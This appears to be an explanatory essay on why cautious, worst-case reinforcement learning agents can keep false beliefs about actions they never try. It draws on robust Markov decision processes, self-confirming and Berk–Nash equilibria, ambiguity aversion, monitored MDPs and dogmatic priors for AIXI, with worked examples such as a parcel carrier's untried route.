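# Model errors that a cautious agent never discovers

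## What an agent's own experience can and cannot show

An agent that learns from experience acts, observes the result, and uses it to choose its next action. The agent may be a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial, error and reward, or it may be a firm setting prices or a person choosing a way to work. It sees only the consequences of what it does. A shop that has always charged ten euros has plenty of evidence about demand at that price but no direct evidence about demand at fifteen.

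Many agents eventually close this gap because they try things by accident or by design. Cautious agents are less likely to. Designers who fear serious mistakes often make an agent choose by the worst case. The agent keeps a collection of models of its environment and takes the course of action that does best under the least favourable of them. Such an agent tends to avoid unfamiliar actions and places, because its models allow the worst results there. If the models are wrong about those places, the agent may never find out, even as it gathers more data and the predictions it can check come true.

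Esponda and Pouzo (2016) point out in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* that wrong beliefs that persist for lack of experimentation are a hallmark of the economic literature on bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) and on self-confirming equilibrium, where a policy looks best under beliefs that its own data never contradict. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same problem in machine learning, where a capable learner comes to know the value of the policy it follows but generally not the value of actions it does not take.

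### States, actions and the worst case

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains from the beginning. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is one of the options available there. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a number it tries to make large, and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, and it can use everything the agent has seen so far and can include randomness.

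Agents rarely know these probabilities exactly. They have estimates with margins of error, and the uncertainty set is the collection of environment models that the agent treats as possible. Grand-Clément suggests fitting the margin for each transition to the number of times somebody has observed it, which in practice leaves the widest margins around actions that nobody has tried. The max-min rule then scores every policy by its lowest expected reward over the set and picks the policy with the highest score:

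max over policies π of ( min over models P in the set of R(π, P) ),

where R is the expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. The winner is the pessimistic policy. One can picture a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary then picks, from the set, the environment that hurts it most.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, construct the set of models differently. Their idealised agent assigns probabilities to a long list of world-models, takes the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, say 95%, and chooses the actions with the best worst-case outcome among those models. Raising the threshold lets in more models and makes the agent more cautious.

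The rule allows some experiments. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state and another to a bad one, but two models disagree about which is which. The agent can choose by coin toss in the first round, see which state results, and then repeat the action if it worked or switch if it failed. Under either model, it gets the reward half the time in the first round and every time afterwards, while no policy that ignores the history can guarantee the reward more than half the time. But this example has no safe option, and the first action reveals which model is right. The situation changes when the agent has a familiar option whose value all its models agree on.

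### What goes into the probability of a history

Write s for states, a for actions and r for rewards, and let h stand for everything the agent has seen up to a given moment. The probability of a particular history is a product:

P(history) = P(s₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × T(r₁, s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × T(r₂, s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

The factors marked π are policy terms. They describe how the agent chooses actions, and for a given history they are the same in every environment. The factors marked T are environment terms. Each gives the probability of a particular reward and next state after an action. Cohen and Hutter use a product of the same form, but their environment terms may depend on the entire history.

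Each environment term in the probability of a history belongs to one state-action pair, and pairs that do not occur in the history contribute no factor. A policy's visited pairs are those it reaches with positive probability. If two environments share a starting distribution and agree at every visited pair, then any history the policy can produce has the same probability in both, factor by factor, however much the environments differ at other pairs.

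If two environments agree on every state-action pair that a policy visits, the agent's experience has the same distribution in both. The visited pairs depend on the environment, but the argument is not circular because it proceeds one step at a time. Both environments start the agent in the same way, so its first action has the same distribution in both. The environments agree on the resulting pair, so the second state also has the same distribution in both, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) carry out this induction for an operator who runs a fleet of units, such as shops or vending machines, on a policy computed in a simulator that may no longer match the world. They show that the likelihood ratio between the two environments stays at exactly one.

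An alarm is any rule for deciding, from the record so far, whether to declare the model wrong. Every record has the same probability in both environments, so by any date the alarm is equally likely to have gone off in either. A rule that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time will therefore catch a real change of this kind at most 5% of the time. Waiting longer does not help, because each further day multiplies the record's probability by the same factor in both environments. A better statistical test or a larger network would not help either, because it would still be a function of the same record.

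Bayesian updating has the same limitation. Cohen and Hutter consider a rival model that copies the true environment until some event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, the truth and the rival give identical probabilities to everything the agent sees, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same number each time and the ratio between them stays at its starting value. Cohen and Hutter rely on this, because the surviving rival keeps their agent away from unprecedented disasters. But if the event is harmless or very good, the agent keeps a groundless fear of it for the same reason.

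A model error that lies only in unvisited pairs is a hidden error, because it changes nothing the agent observes. But the model must match the world completely at the visited pairs. Parikh and colleagues warn that equal averages are not enough when an unrecorded variable drives the outcomes. For example, a familiar action might have the same long-run success rate in two worlds, but its successes might come in runs in only one of them, and a patient observer would notice the runs.

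### Two worlds behind one record

Suppose an agent must deliver a parcel every day by one of two routes. The known route succeeds on 60% of days, independently from day to day, and every model in the agent's uncertainty set has this figure right. Nobody has tried the other route. The models put its success rate between 20% and 50%, and none includes any possibility of disaster there.

The pessimist takes the known route because its worst case is a 60% chance of success, compared with 20% for the untried route. In this example even an optimist would take the known route, since the most favourable model gives the untried one only 50%. Trying the other route for information also looks pointless to the agent, so it never does. No result that is possible under its models would change its choice, and its chance of success on each trip would be at least ten percentage points lower.

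Here are two ways the world might really be.

| | Known route: success | Untried route: success | Untried route: irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the set | 60% | 20% to 50% | none |
| World A | 60% | 90% | none |
| World B | 60% | 40% | 1 in 1,000 trips |

Both worlds lie outside the set. World A does because its 90% success rate is above every model's figure. World B's exclusion is less obvious because its 40% success rate is within the models' range, but one in a thousand trips there ends in an irreversible loss, and no model in the set allows for such a loss. An uncertainty set that does not contain the true environment is misspecified. Esponda and Pouzo define the term this way for economic agents, and *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies it to AI systems whose own policy generates the data they learn from, adding the condition that the true environment must not even be a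 limit of models in the class.

After 1,000 days on the known route, the agent has seen about 600 successes, and in 95 cases out of 100 between 570 and 630. Any particular sequence with k successes and 1,000 − k failures has probability 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. This probability is the same in World A, in World B and under every model in the set, because the untried route contributes no factor to it. An auditor who checks the models against these data will find an excellent fit, but only for the known route.

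A third world, in which the untried route is safe and succeeds on 35% of days, is inside the agent's set and would produce the same record as the other two. The agent therefore cannot tell from its own data whether its set is misspecified, let alone in which direction. It could use data from one route to learn about the other only if it assumed a link between them, such as the same weather affecting both.

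The direction of a model's error matters for safety. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proves its safety guarantee on the assumption that the uncertainty set contains the true dynamics. It adds that safety can still hold without that assumption if the worst case in the set is at least as bad as the truth. World A meets this condition because the models overstate the danger of the untried route, but World B does not, because the models leave out the worst outcome. An agent would need information from outside its own record to tell whether the condition holds.

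### Untried actions, unreached states, unseen rewards

Gaps in an agent's record can arise in several ways, and some are harder to fill than others. An untried action is the easiest to fill, because the agent is already in a familiar state where the action is available, and trying it once would give an observation. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a retailer that sells out. The retailer learns that every item in stock found a buyer, but not whether a larger order would also have sold. They prove that if no retailer in the fleet ever places the larger order, the mean outcome of that order is not identified, meaning that no amount of data from the existing policy can determine it without further assumptions.

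A state the agent has never reached is harder to learn about than an untried action in a familiar state. The agent has tried none of the actions there, and reaching it may take a particular sequence of steps that each look unattractive on their own. If an untried route led to a district with its own streets, one trip would show the agent only one of them. The agent may not even have a model that includes the district.

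Exploring does not help an agent learn about rewards it can never observe. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards pass through a monitor, such as a human supervisor or a sensor, that sometimes hides them. When the supervisor leaves, the task stays the same, but the agent no longer sees its rewards. In the paper's example, an agent can go up to reach bars of gold, right to reach a snake, or left to reach either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. However often it goes left, it never observes the result. An agent that assumes the worst about what it cannot observe therefore chooses the gold, even if the treasure is on the left.

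A hidden reward appears in the record as a blank, and its factor in the product above is the same whatever the reward was. Visiting a state-action pair therefore protects the agent from error only if the record also includes what happened there. In the extreme case, which *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls hopeless, no reward is ever observable. Every policy is then best for some reward function that the agent cannot rule out.

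### Never visited and rarely visited

The argument that no alarm can work applies to pairs the agent visits with probability zero. If the probability is small but positive, an alarm can work in principle, but often only after a long wait. If the agent reaches a pair with probability e at each step, independently of the past, the expected wait for the first visit is 1/e steps. With a one in a thousand chance each day, the expected wait is 1,000 days, and about 37% of agents will still not have visited the pair by then.

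The evidence separating two environments can be measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. When an agent chooses among separate options, a standard identity gives this evidence as the sum, over all options, of the expected number of visits to each option times the divergence that one visit reveals. *Improved Analysis of Adaptive Task Allocation and Non-Stationary Processing Times* (2026) proves a version for a scheduler that assigns tasks to workers of unknown speed. The scheduler's rule contributes zero because it is the same function of the past in both environments, and unrevealed processing times also contribute zero.

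*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the Markov case, where the policy terms also cancel in the likelihood ratio. Its upper bound on the evidence is the largest difference at any state-action pair multiplied by the number of steps. The bound must hold for every policy, including the most revealing one, so it may be large even for a policy that avoids that pair and collects no evidence.

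If the agent strays onto the untried route one day in a thousand, it needs about 8,000 days, or 22 years, in World A to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the best model in its set, the one with a success rate of 50%. Those odds require about 3 units of evidence, and each trip yields about 0.37, so the agent must make some eight trips. In World B, the observation that would settle the matter is the irreversible loss itself, which happens on average once in 1,000 trips, or once in a million days at this rate of straying. Uneventful trips before then provide very little evidence, since it takes almost 700 of them to halve the likelihood of World B relative to a safe world with the same success rate.

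Parikh and colleagues use this point to derive a limit on any detector. Its alarm rate in the changed world can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the probability that the agent visits the changed pairs at least once, which is at most the expected number of visits. If the agent strays one day in a thousand, that probability is below 10% over 100 days. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore go off at most about 15% of the time in World A.

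An agent whose probability of exploring shrinks toward zero may never try the unknown route. If it tries the route with probability 5% on the first day and halves that probability every day after, the expected number of trips over all future time is 0.1, so at least nine in ten such agents never take the route.

### Too wide or wrong

A set of models that contains the truth can keep the agent from exploring too, not only one that excludes it. If the models' range for the untried route is widened to run from 20% to 95%, the set includes World A, but the worst case is still 20%, so the pessimist still takes the known route. The agents of Kazemipour and colleagues are always in this position for rewards they cannot see. Their set consists of all environments that the observable rewards cannot tell apart, so it includes the true one by construction, yet they may still forgo the treasure.

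Esponda and Pouzo make the corresponding point about beliefs. Their framework measures a model's fit only at the pairs the policy visits, weighting each by how often it occurs. An agent can therefore settle on false beliefs about all other pairs, even if its set of models contains the true one. In one of their examples, a monopolist chooses between a low and a high price. If it never charges the high price, its data cannot rule out any belief about what would happen at that price, including the belief that nobody would buy.

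An observer can't tell the agent with the wide set from the agent with the wrong set, since both take the known route forever. The difference shows once they are made to take the other route. Suppose each agent in World A is sent on 30 trips along the untried route, and 27 succeed. The agent with the wide set can then narrow its range to the usual 95% margin, roughly 73% to 98%. Its worst case is now above 60%, so it switches routes permanently.

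The agent whose models stop at 50% has no such model to move to. If it only looks for the best fit within its set, it will settle on 50%, the nearest value available, and return to the known route despite having seen 27 successes. To benefit from the trips, it also needs a test that can reject the whole set. The trips now provide evidence for such a test, because at a 50% success rate, nine or more successes in the first ten trips would occur only about 1% of the time.

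## How pessimism keeps a false model in place

An agent that avoids an action gets no data about it, so it has no reason to stop avoiding it. At each decision, the agent works out the worst case of each available action under its current models and takes the action whose worst case is best. It sees what that action leads to and learns nothing about the others. It then discards any models that the result contradicts, which may change its estimate for the action it took but leaves the worst cases of the other actions unchanged. At the next decision, the agent usually chooses the same action again.

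Suppose options A and B might each succeed anywhere between 20% and 90% of the time, and results from one give no information about the other. Their worst cases are equal, so the agent tosses a coin and starts with A. If A's true success rate is 60%, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70% after 100 trials and from 59% to 61% after 10,000. A's worst case has then risen from 20% to 59%, while B's is still 20%. The agent therefore keeps choosing A, and further trials make that choice look better justified even though a coin toss decided it.

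The pessimistic agent keeps choosing A even if A is poor. If A succeeds only 25% of the time, its worst case after 10,000 trials is about 24%, still above B's worst case of 20%. An agent that judged B by the middle of its range, 55%, would have switched to B long before then. The pessimist stays with A because new data only remove models from its set, which can raise an action's worst case but never lower it.

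### Beliefs that the agent's own data confirm

Economists call a resting point of this loop a self-confirming equilibrium. Most of their work concerns games, but for a single agent the environment simply takes the place of the opponents. Write F(a, θ) for the distribution of observations that action a produces if model θ is true, and θ* for the true model. An action a and a belief form a self-confirming equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

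1. Confirmed beliefs: every model θ that the agent considers possible satisfies F(a, θ) = F(a, θ*).
2. Best reply: under this belief, no other action has a higher value by the agent's own criterion.

The criterion may be expected reward, as for an ordinary Bayesian, or worst-case reward, as for a pessimist. The first condition restricts only beliefs about a, so the agent may be completely wrong about everything else. If the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single action, the observations cover the state-action pairs that the policy visits, and any error that remains in a confirmed belief is a hidden error. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) quotes a 1937 passage in which Friedrich Hayek observed that an equilibrium may exist only because some people never get the chance to learn facts that would make them change their plans.

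A self-confirming equilibrium can arise even when the agent's models include the true one, as the example of the monopolist who never charges the high price showed. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) contrasts self-confirming equilibrium with misspecified learning, in which the agent's models exclude the truth and may not fit even the data it sees.

Berk–Nash equilibrium covers misspecified learning, in which the agent's class of models does not contain the true one. Berk showed in 1966 that a Bayesian in this position ends up believing the models in the class that are closest to the truth. In equilibrium, the agent must still choose the behaviour with the highest expected reward given its beliefs, but the condition on those beliefs is weaker. Every model the agent considers possible must minimise, within the class, the Kullback–Leibler divergence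 between the observations that its behaviour actually produces and those the model predicts, and this minimum need not be zero.

Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a fair coin and an agent whose models allow only a 25%, 30%, 60% or 90% chance of heads. The 60% model diverges least from the true odds (about 0.02, compared with 0.09 for the 30% model), so the agent becomes certain of it, although half the tosses come up tails. If the agent's only models are 25% and 75%, the two fit equally well, and it swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. Anybody who looked at the record of tosses could see that these models are wrong, but the agent does not because it only compares its models with each other.

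The two kinds of error can occur together. In Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, a worker chooses between an income of 1 and an income of 2, and the higher income takes effort worth 0.4. The average tax rate is 25% on the lower income and 50% on the higher one. After tax and effort, the lower income is worth 0.75 and the higher one 0.6, so the worker would do better to earn less. But the worker believes that one rate applies to all incomes. After earning 2 and paying half of it in tax, the worker expects the lower income to leave only 0.5, and so keeps earning 2.

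In Lanzani's version, the worker also overestimates how much tax bills vary at random. That mistake shows in the data, so this is a Berk–Nash equilibrium but not a self-confirming one. If the worker had the variation right, the model would predict every tax bill at the chosen income perfectly, and its mistake about the lower income would be a hidden error. The worker is not pessimistic in either case, so extrapolating from a narrow record is enough to start the loop.

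### Which choices survive at each degree of aversion

Economists use "ambiguity" for uncertainty about which probability model is right, and Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, study what happens as agents come to dislike it more. Their agents value an action a by

V(a) = φ⁻¹( average over models θ of φ(R(a, θ)) ),

where R(a, θ) is the expected payoff of a under model θ and the average uses the agent's beliefs. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected payoff. The more φ bends downwards, the more a low payoff under one model outweighs a high payoff under another, and in the limit only the worst model counts.

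Their main theorem concerns agents who can observe their own payoffs. As aversion to ambiguity increases, the set of self-confirming equilibria can grow but cannot shrink. The proof is short. Take a familiar action a and an alternative b. After long experience, all the models still in play give a the same expected payoff, which is its true one, so the agent's attitude to ambiguity has no effect on a's value. The models still disagree about b, and a more averse agent values b less on account of the disagreement. With the same beliefs,

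The more averse agent and the less averse agent assign the same value to a. The less averse agent values a at least as highly as b, and the more averse agent values b no more highly than the less averse agent does. The more averse agent therefore also values a at least as highly as b.

So whatever kept the less averse agent choosing a also keeps the more averse agent choosing it. Battigalli and colleagues call this a kind of status quo bias. Their paper opens with an Italian proverb about people who leave an old road for a new one, knowing what they give up but not what they will find.

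A game of matching pennies shows the size of the effect. In each round, a player meets a new opponent from a large population and first chooses between an outside option, a low-stakes game, and a high-stakes game. The outside option pays a fixed amount slightly above 1, here 1.25. In either game, the player calls heads or tails and tries to match the opponent's coin. A match pays 2 and a mismatch pays 1 in the low-stakes game, while a match pays 4 and a mismatch pays 0 in the high-stakes game. The opponents want a mismatch, and they settle on showing heads half the time in any game that is actually played.

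A player who is neutral towards ambiguity always ends up in the high-stakes game, because calling the side they think more likely has an expected payoff of at least 2 there, whatever they believe about the opponents. The low-stakes game is worth only 1.5 once it is familiar.

An averse player who has played the low-stakes game for years knows that it is worth 1.5 but has no data on the high-stakes game. The belief that most discourages a switch gives equal probability to two models, one in which every opponent in the high-stakes game shows heads and one in which every opponent shows tails. Either call is then worth 4 under one model and 0 under the other. Battigalli and colleagues use the function φ(x) = −e^(−αx), where α measures aversion. The high-stakes game is worth almost 2 to this player when α is close to 0 and about 0.68 when α is 1. Its value falls to 1.5 when α reaches roughly 0.26,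 and at or above that level the player can stay in the low-stakes game permanently.

Staying with the outside option requires much more aversion, because a player who has tried neither game must also reject the low-stakes one, which pays at least 1 whatever happens. If the outside option pays 1.25, the paper's equations give a threshold α of about 2.44.

| Choice | Possible payoffs | Average payoff once familiar | Can last if α is |
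|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes game | 0 or 4 | 2 | any value |
| Low-stakes game | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | about 0.26 or more |
| Outside option | 1.25 | 1.25 | about 2.44 or more |

The bottom row includes the pure worst-case rule, because a maximally pessimistic player compares 1.25 with worst cases of 1 and 0 and never plays. The top row includes it too, because a pessimist who somehow became familiar with the high-stakes game would know that it is worth 2 and would keep playing it. The theorem shows which choices can last, but not how likely an agent is to arrive at each.

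The result depends on several assumptions, one of which is that players cannot bind themselves to a random device. If a player could let such a device enter the high-stakes game and call heads or tails with equal probability, the expected payoff would be 2 whatever the opponents did, and neither inferior choice would persist. More generally, Battigalli and colleagues find that with observable payoffs and binding randomisation, aversion to ambiguity has no effect on the set of equilibria. The device must be binding because an ambiguity-averse player who sees it come up heads then faces an ambiguous bet on heads and would rather back out.

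A pessimistic AI agent can also randomize among its actions, but this leads it to try new ones only if it has untried actions whose risks cancel. An agent with a single untried route, like the parcel carrier, has nothing to offset that route's risk, so any mixture that includes it has a worst case below the known route's 60%.

Payoffs must also be observable. If the player never learns the result of a round, it stays uncertain about a game however long it plays. In equilibrium, a player using the worst-case rule then chooses only the outside option, which a neutral player never chooses, so the two rules have no equilibria in common. The traps disappear if the agent can observe its payoffs and gets the same information whatever it does, because it can then learn the value of every action by taking any one of them. Every self-confirming equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium.

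### Agents that experiment on purpose

The players in the matching-pennies game look only at the current round. An agent that cares about the future has a reason to experiment, but it eventually stops and keeps any errors its experiments did not reveal. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, study an ambiguity-averse agent that puts some weight on later rewards and plans ahead, knowing that its own preferences may shift as it learns. They prove that its actions and beliefs converge with probability one. In the limit, its action is the best one for a single period given its belief, and its belief gives probability one to models that it cannot tell apart from the truth by taking that action. This is again a self-confirming equilibrium.

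Ambiguity aversion also affects how soon the agent stops experimenting. If the agent learns only from its payoffs, an action teaches it something only when its models disagree about that action's payoffs, and an ambiguity-averse agent dislikes exactly those actions. Suppose it can draw a ball from either of two urns and knows the mix of colours in only one. Only a draw from the unknown urn would be informative, but the agent values that draw less because the mix is unknown. Battigalli and colleagues identify special conditions under which aversion leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. They argue that even then it tends to stifle experimentation and makes the agent more likely to get stuck in what they call a certainty trap. This fills part of the gap left by the 2015 theorem, which covers where the agent can end up but not how it gets there.

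### When more fear dislodges an agent

Whether a false model survives depends on what the agent can observe as well as on its pessimism. In a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, Formenti calls one kind of feedback more informative than another if, whatever the agent does, it can infer from the first everything it could infer from the second. He proves that any behaviour that can last under the more informative feedback can also last under the less informative one, because less informative feedback rules out fewer models. Complete feedback rules out every model except the true one, while feedback that is the same whatever happens rules out none. Removing one of an agent's sensors therefore never removes any of its traps, and may add new ones.

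One might expect a similar rule for fear, and for agents who trust that the truth is somewhere among their models the 2015 theorem supplies it. Formenti's agents doubt even that. They take each of their models as a reference point and ask how badly an action could do if the truth lay somewhere off to the side. The value of action a under a model q is

min over all distributions p of ( R(a, p) + c(p, q) ),

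where the penalty c(p, q) is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. One can picture an adversary who may replace q with something worse but must pay for the distance. Low penalties mean a strong fear of misspecification.

In the thesis's counterexample, a player chooses between H and T. H yields 1 if the opponent plays L and 0 if the opponent plays R, while T yields ½ either way. Every opponent plays L, and the player observes this and believes it. The player values H at the minimum over p of p + k(1 − p)², where p is a supposed probability of L and k(1 − p)² is the penalty for departing from the belief that L is certain. With k = 1, the minimum lies at p = ½ and equals ¾, so the player prefers H. With any k below ½, the minimum lies at p = 0 and equals k, so the player switches to T. This more pessimistic player gives up an action that yields 1 for one that yields ½, despite complete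 feedback and an exactly correct belief.

The first step of the 2015 proof fails here because it requires that aversion not affect the value of the familiar action. Fear of misspecification does affect that value, and may lower it by more than it lowers the value of another action. It does not lower the value of T, whose payoff does not depend on the opponent. Greater fear can therefore break the loop, but it does so by pushing the agent towards the action least sensitive to error, which may not be one that would correct a mistake.

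Formenti restores the theorem with two conditions. The agent must observe its payoffs, and when it evaluates an action under a model, the adversary may only use alternatives that predict the same observations for that action as the model does. Since payoffs are among the observations, all these alternatives give the action the same expected payoff, so the adversary cannot lower it. Only the disagreement between models still affects the agent's evaluation, and more aversion again means at least as many self-confirming outcomes. Formenti points out that such agents behave as if they no longer feared misspecification proper, which is the fear that made the theorem fail.

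A designer can make an agent more cautious by enlarging its uncertainty set, but the effect depends on which margins the designer widens. If they are only the margins around untried actions, the familiar action keeps its value while the untried ones look worse, so the agent is even less likely to try them and correct its model. Widening the margins around every action, including those with thousands of trials, also lowers the worst case of the familiar action, and the agent may then switch to another.

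### A prior that threatens hell

An agent can get stuck with a false model even if it does not plan for the worst case. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some prior probability to every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less. AIXI's set of models is as large as one could reasonably ask for, and it includes the true environment if that environment is computable.

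For any computable policy π, however foolish, Leike and Hutter build a prior that makes AIXI follow it. They start from an ordinary mixture ξ of all computable environments and add one more environment, ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. From the first action that departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. They call this going to hell, and they call the prior dogmatic because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

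The new prior gives ν a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. Rescaled to add up to one, these weights become 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. While it follows π, both environments predict the same observations, so the weights never change, even after a million steps. The same happens with the rival model in Cohen and Hutter's argument.

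At each step, the agent compares departing from π with following it. Departing earns nothing in ν and at most the maximum reward of 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π has the value that ξ predicts for it. As long as that value is above ε, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes. The agent may depart from π once it expects almost nothing from following it, since it then has little to lose.

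A Bayesian and a pessimist differ in how strongly they must believe such a threat before it deters them. Suppose obedience is worth 0.6, and a departure is worth 0.9 if hell does not exist and 0 if it does. A Bayesian who gives hell a probability w expects 0.9 × (1 − w) from departing, so it obeys only if w is above one third. A pessimist judges each action by its worst case, so it obeys as long as hell is in its set of models.

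Leike and Hutter present the dogmatic prior as an unlucky or adversarial choice. Such a choice matters more for an agent that acts than for one that only predicts. If an agent only has to predict a computable sequence, switching from one universal prior to another changes its number of mistakes by at most a constant. It sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so the data gradually correct a bad prior. An agent that acts lacks this protection, and Leike and Hutter conclude that no general guarantee of this kind can exist for AIXI. They add that an extra exploration component or some optimism can alleviate the problem.

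### Fear that fades when the models fit

The agents so far have a fixed degree of caution. It seems more sensible to let caution depend on experience, so that an agent whose models keep failing grows warier and one whose models do well relaxes. Lanzani builds such an agent. Its value for an action a is

average over models q of min over p of ( E_p[u] + (1/λ) × D(p, q) ),

where E_p[u] is the expected payoff under p and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number λ is the agent's concern for misspecification. Near zero it makes departures from the models prohibitively expensive, and the agent simply maximises expected payoff. As λ grows, the agent approaches the worst-case rule.

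After t periods, Lanzani's benchmark agent sets

λ = LLR / (c × t).

LLR is a log-likelihood ratio that measures how much better the best distribution from a wider class fits the past than the best of the agent's own models does. Dividing it by t gives the average misfit per period, and c is a constant. Lanzani proves that with a suitable c the rule has two properties. The agent's long-run average payoff is never much below what it could guarantee itself against every possible outcome, even if its models are wrong. And if its models are nearly right, it loses almost nothing beyond what an ordinary Bayesian could already lose in a self-confirming trap.

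Lanzani shows that if an agent whose models never fit perfectly settles on one action, the kind of action depends on how severely the agent judges its models. A lenient agent, whose concern about model error becomes negligible relative to the average misfit, settles in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A demanding agent, whose concern outgrows the misfit without limit, ends up choosing by the worst case, so its pessimism results from its models' visible failure to fit. The benchmark agent lies in between and keeps a concern equal to the misfit at its chosen action divided by c. For example, the tax bills of the worker with the wrong idea of taxes vary less than the worker's model predicts, so the misfit stays positive. The remaining concern pulls the worker towards the lower income, which reduces the bias.

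A model that fits well at the few actions a cautious agent takes may wrongly reassure it. Suppose the worker's model has the random variation right. At the chosen income, the model now predicts the tax bills exactly, so the average misfit falls to zero and the worker's concern disappears. The earlier mistake about random variation had helped because it happened to show up in the data. Without it, the worker still believes that the lower income would leave 0.5, when it would leave 0.75, and now believes this without reservation. This conclusion is an inference. Although Lanzani's formula for the long-run misfit gives zero here, the theorem about which actions can last leaves out models that fit perfectly. The conclusion is consistent with Lanzani's second property, which explicitly allows self-confirming traps.

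A single λ covers all actions, so a good fit at one action also makes the agent less cautious about the others. Lanzani justifies using a single number by arguing that people doubt a model's defining assumption, such as a flat tax rate, rather than each estimate made within it. In an application to monetary policy, the single λ leads to cycles. A central bank chooses between a conservative and an aggressive policy, and its models don't account for the aggressive policy making inflation more variable. Under the conservative policy the models fit well, so concern fades and the bank switches to the aggressive one. The models then fit badly, concern rises, and the bank returns to the conservative policy. If c is small enough, neither policy can last.

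As its concern fades, an agent can either stay with the familiar action or try a new one, depending on what its models predict for the untried action. If they predict a worse result than the familiar action gives, the agent stays where it is and grows more confident. If they predict a better one, the agent tries it, which is how the central bank discovers its mistake. But in Lanzani's environment, past actions don't change later periods, so the bank can always go back. Where losses are irreversible, the misfit might appear only after the damage, and the agent would have been reassured by a record that had no bearing on the danger. That too goes beyond what Lanzani proves.

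One could give each action its own level of concern, which falls only as the agent gathers data on that action. This would prevent false comfort about untried actions, but concern about them would stay high forever, so the agent would again avoid them and never gather the data that could lower it.

### Which false models last

Most research on misspecified learning takes the agent's set of models as given. Esponda and Pouzo place the question of which misspecifications are likely to persist, and why, in an emerging strand of work. Lanzani lists a handful of papers, most of them from 2023 and 2024, in which agents can lose a wrong model through a sudden realisation, evolutionary pressure or a learning algorithm. Lanzani also lists two earlier papers in which agents switch models after a statistical specification test. In all of these papers, Lanzani notes, the agents fully trust the models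 they currently hold.

These mechanisms should differ sharply in how well they can deal with a hidden error, though this is again an inference. A specification test that uses only the agent's own record cannot detect an error that leaves no trace there. Evolutionary pressure might succeed, because it compares agents with one another. If some shops believe that customers would accept a higher price, and they are right, they earn more than the cautious shops. Their model can then spread even though no cautious shop ever sees a figure that contradicts its own model. This works only if some agent charges the higher price. If all the agents learned the same fear, or all run copies of one pessimistic policy, none of them does, and the false model has no competitor.

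## When a hidden error does harm

Many hidden errors do no harm. If the parcel carrier's untried route succeeded on only 10% of days, all the carrier's models would be wrong, since the lowest success rate in any of them is 20%. But a carrier that knew the truth would still take the known route. One can test whether an error matters by asking whether the agent would act differently, now or in any situation it might later face, if it knew the truth.

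In World A, the untried route succeeds on 90% of days, and the carrier would switch to it at once if it knew this. Because of the error, it stays on the worse route and loses about three deliveries every ten days for as long as the error lasts. In World B, the untried route succeeds on 40% of days and one trip in 1,000 along it ends in an irreversible loss, so knowing the truth would not change what the carrier does today. But if a landslide closed the known route, the carrier would need to know about the danger, and none of its models includes it.

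False danger and false safety also differ in how an agent discovers them. A false fear can last forever, because the agent avoids the evidence against it. An agent that wrongly trusts a place will go there once it looks attractive enough, but it may discover its error through an accident. It can learn from an accident it survives, but the correction comes too late if the accident leads into a trap, a state from which lost value can never be recovered. A pessimist can hold both kinds of error for a long time, since it also has no reason to visit a place that looks safe but unrewarding, like the untried route in World B.

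### Two systems behind one feedback rule

Control theory has an exact condition for when ignorance of this kind hides a better action. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, studies the linear–quadratic regulator, a standard model of how to hold a system near a target while random disturbances push it away. In the simplest version the state x is a single number, the deviation from the target. The controller applies an input u, and the next deviation is

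x(next) = a·x + b·u + noise.

The number a is the share of a deviation that remains if the controller does nothing, and b is the strength of the input. Each step costs Q·x² + R·u², so deviations and effort are both expensive. If the controller knows a and b, its best rule over a long run is linear feedback, u = −k·x, with a gain k that depends on a, b, Q and R. Under this rule,

x(next) = (a − b·k)·x + noise.

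The factor a − b·k describes the closed loop, meaning the system and its controller together. As long as the controller keeps to its rule, its data determine only this number, not a or b separately.

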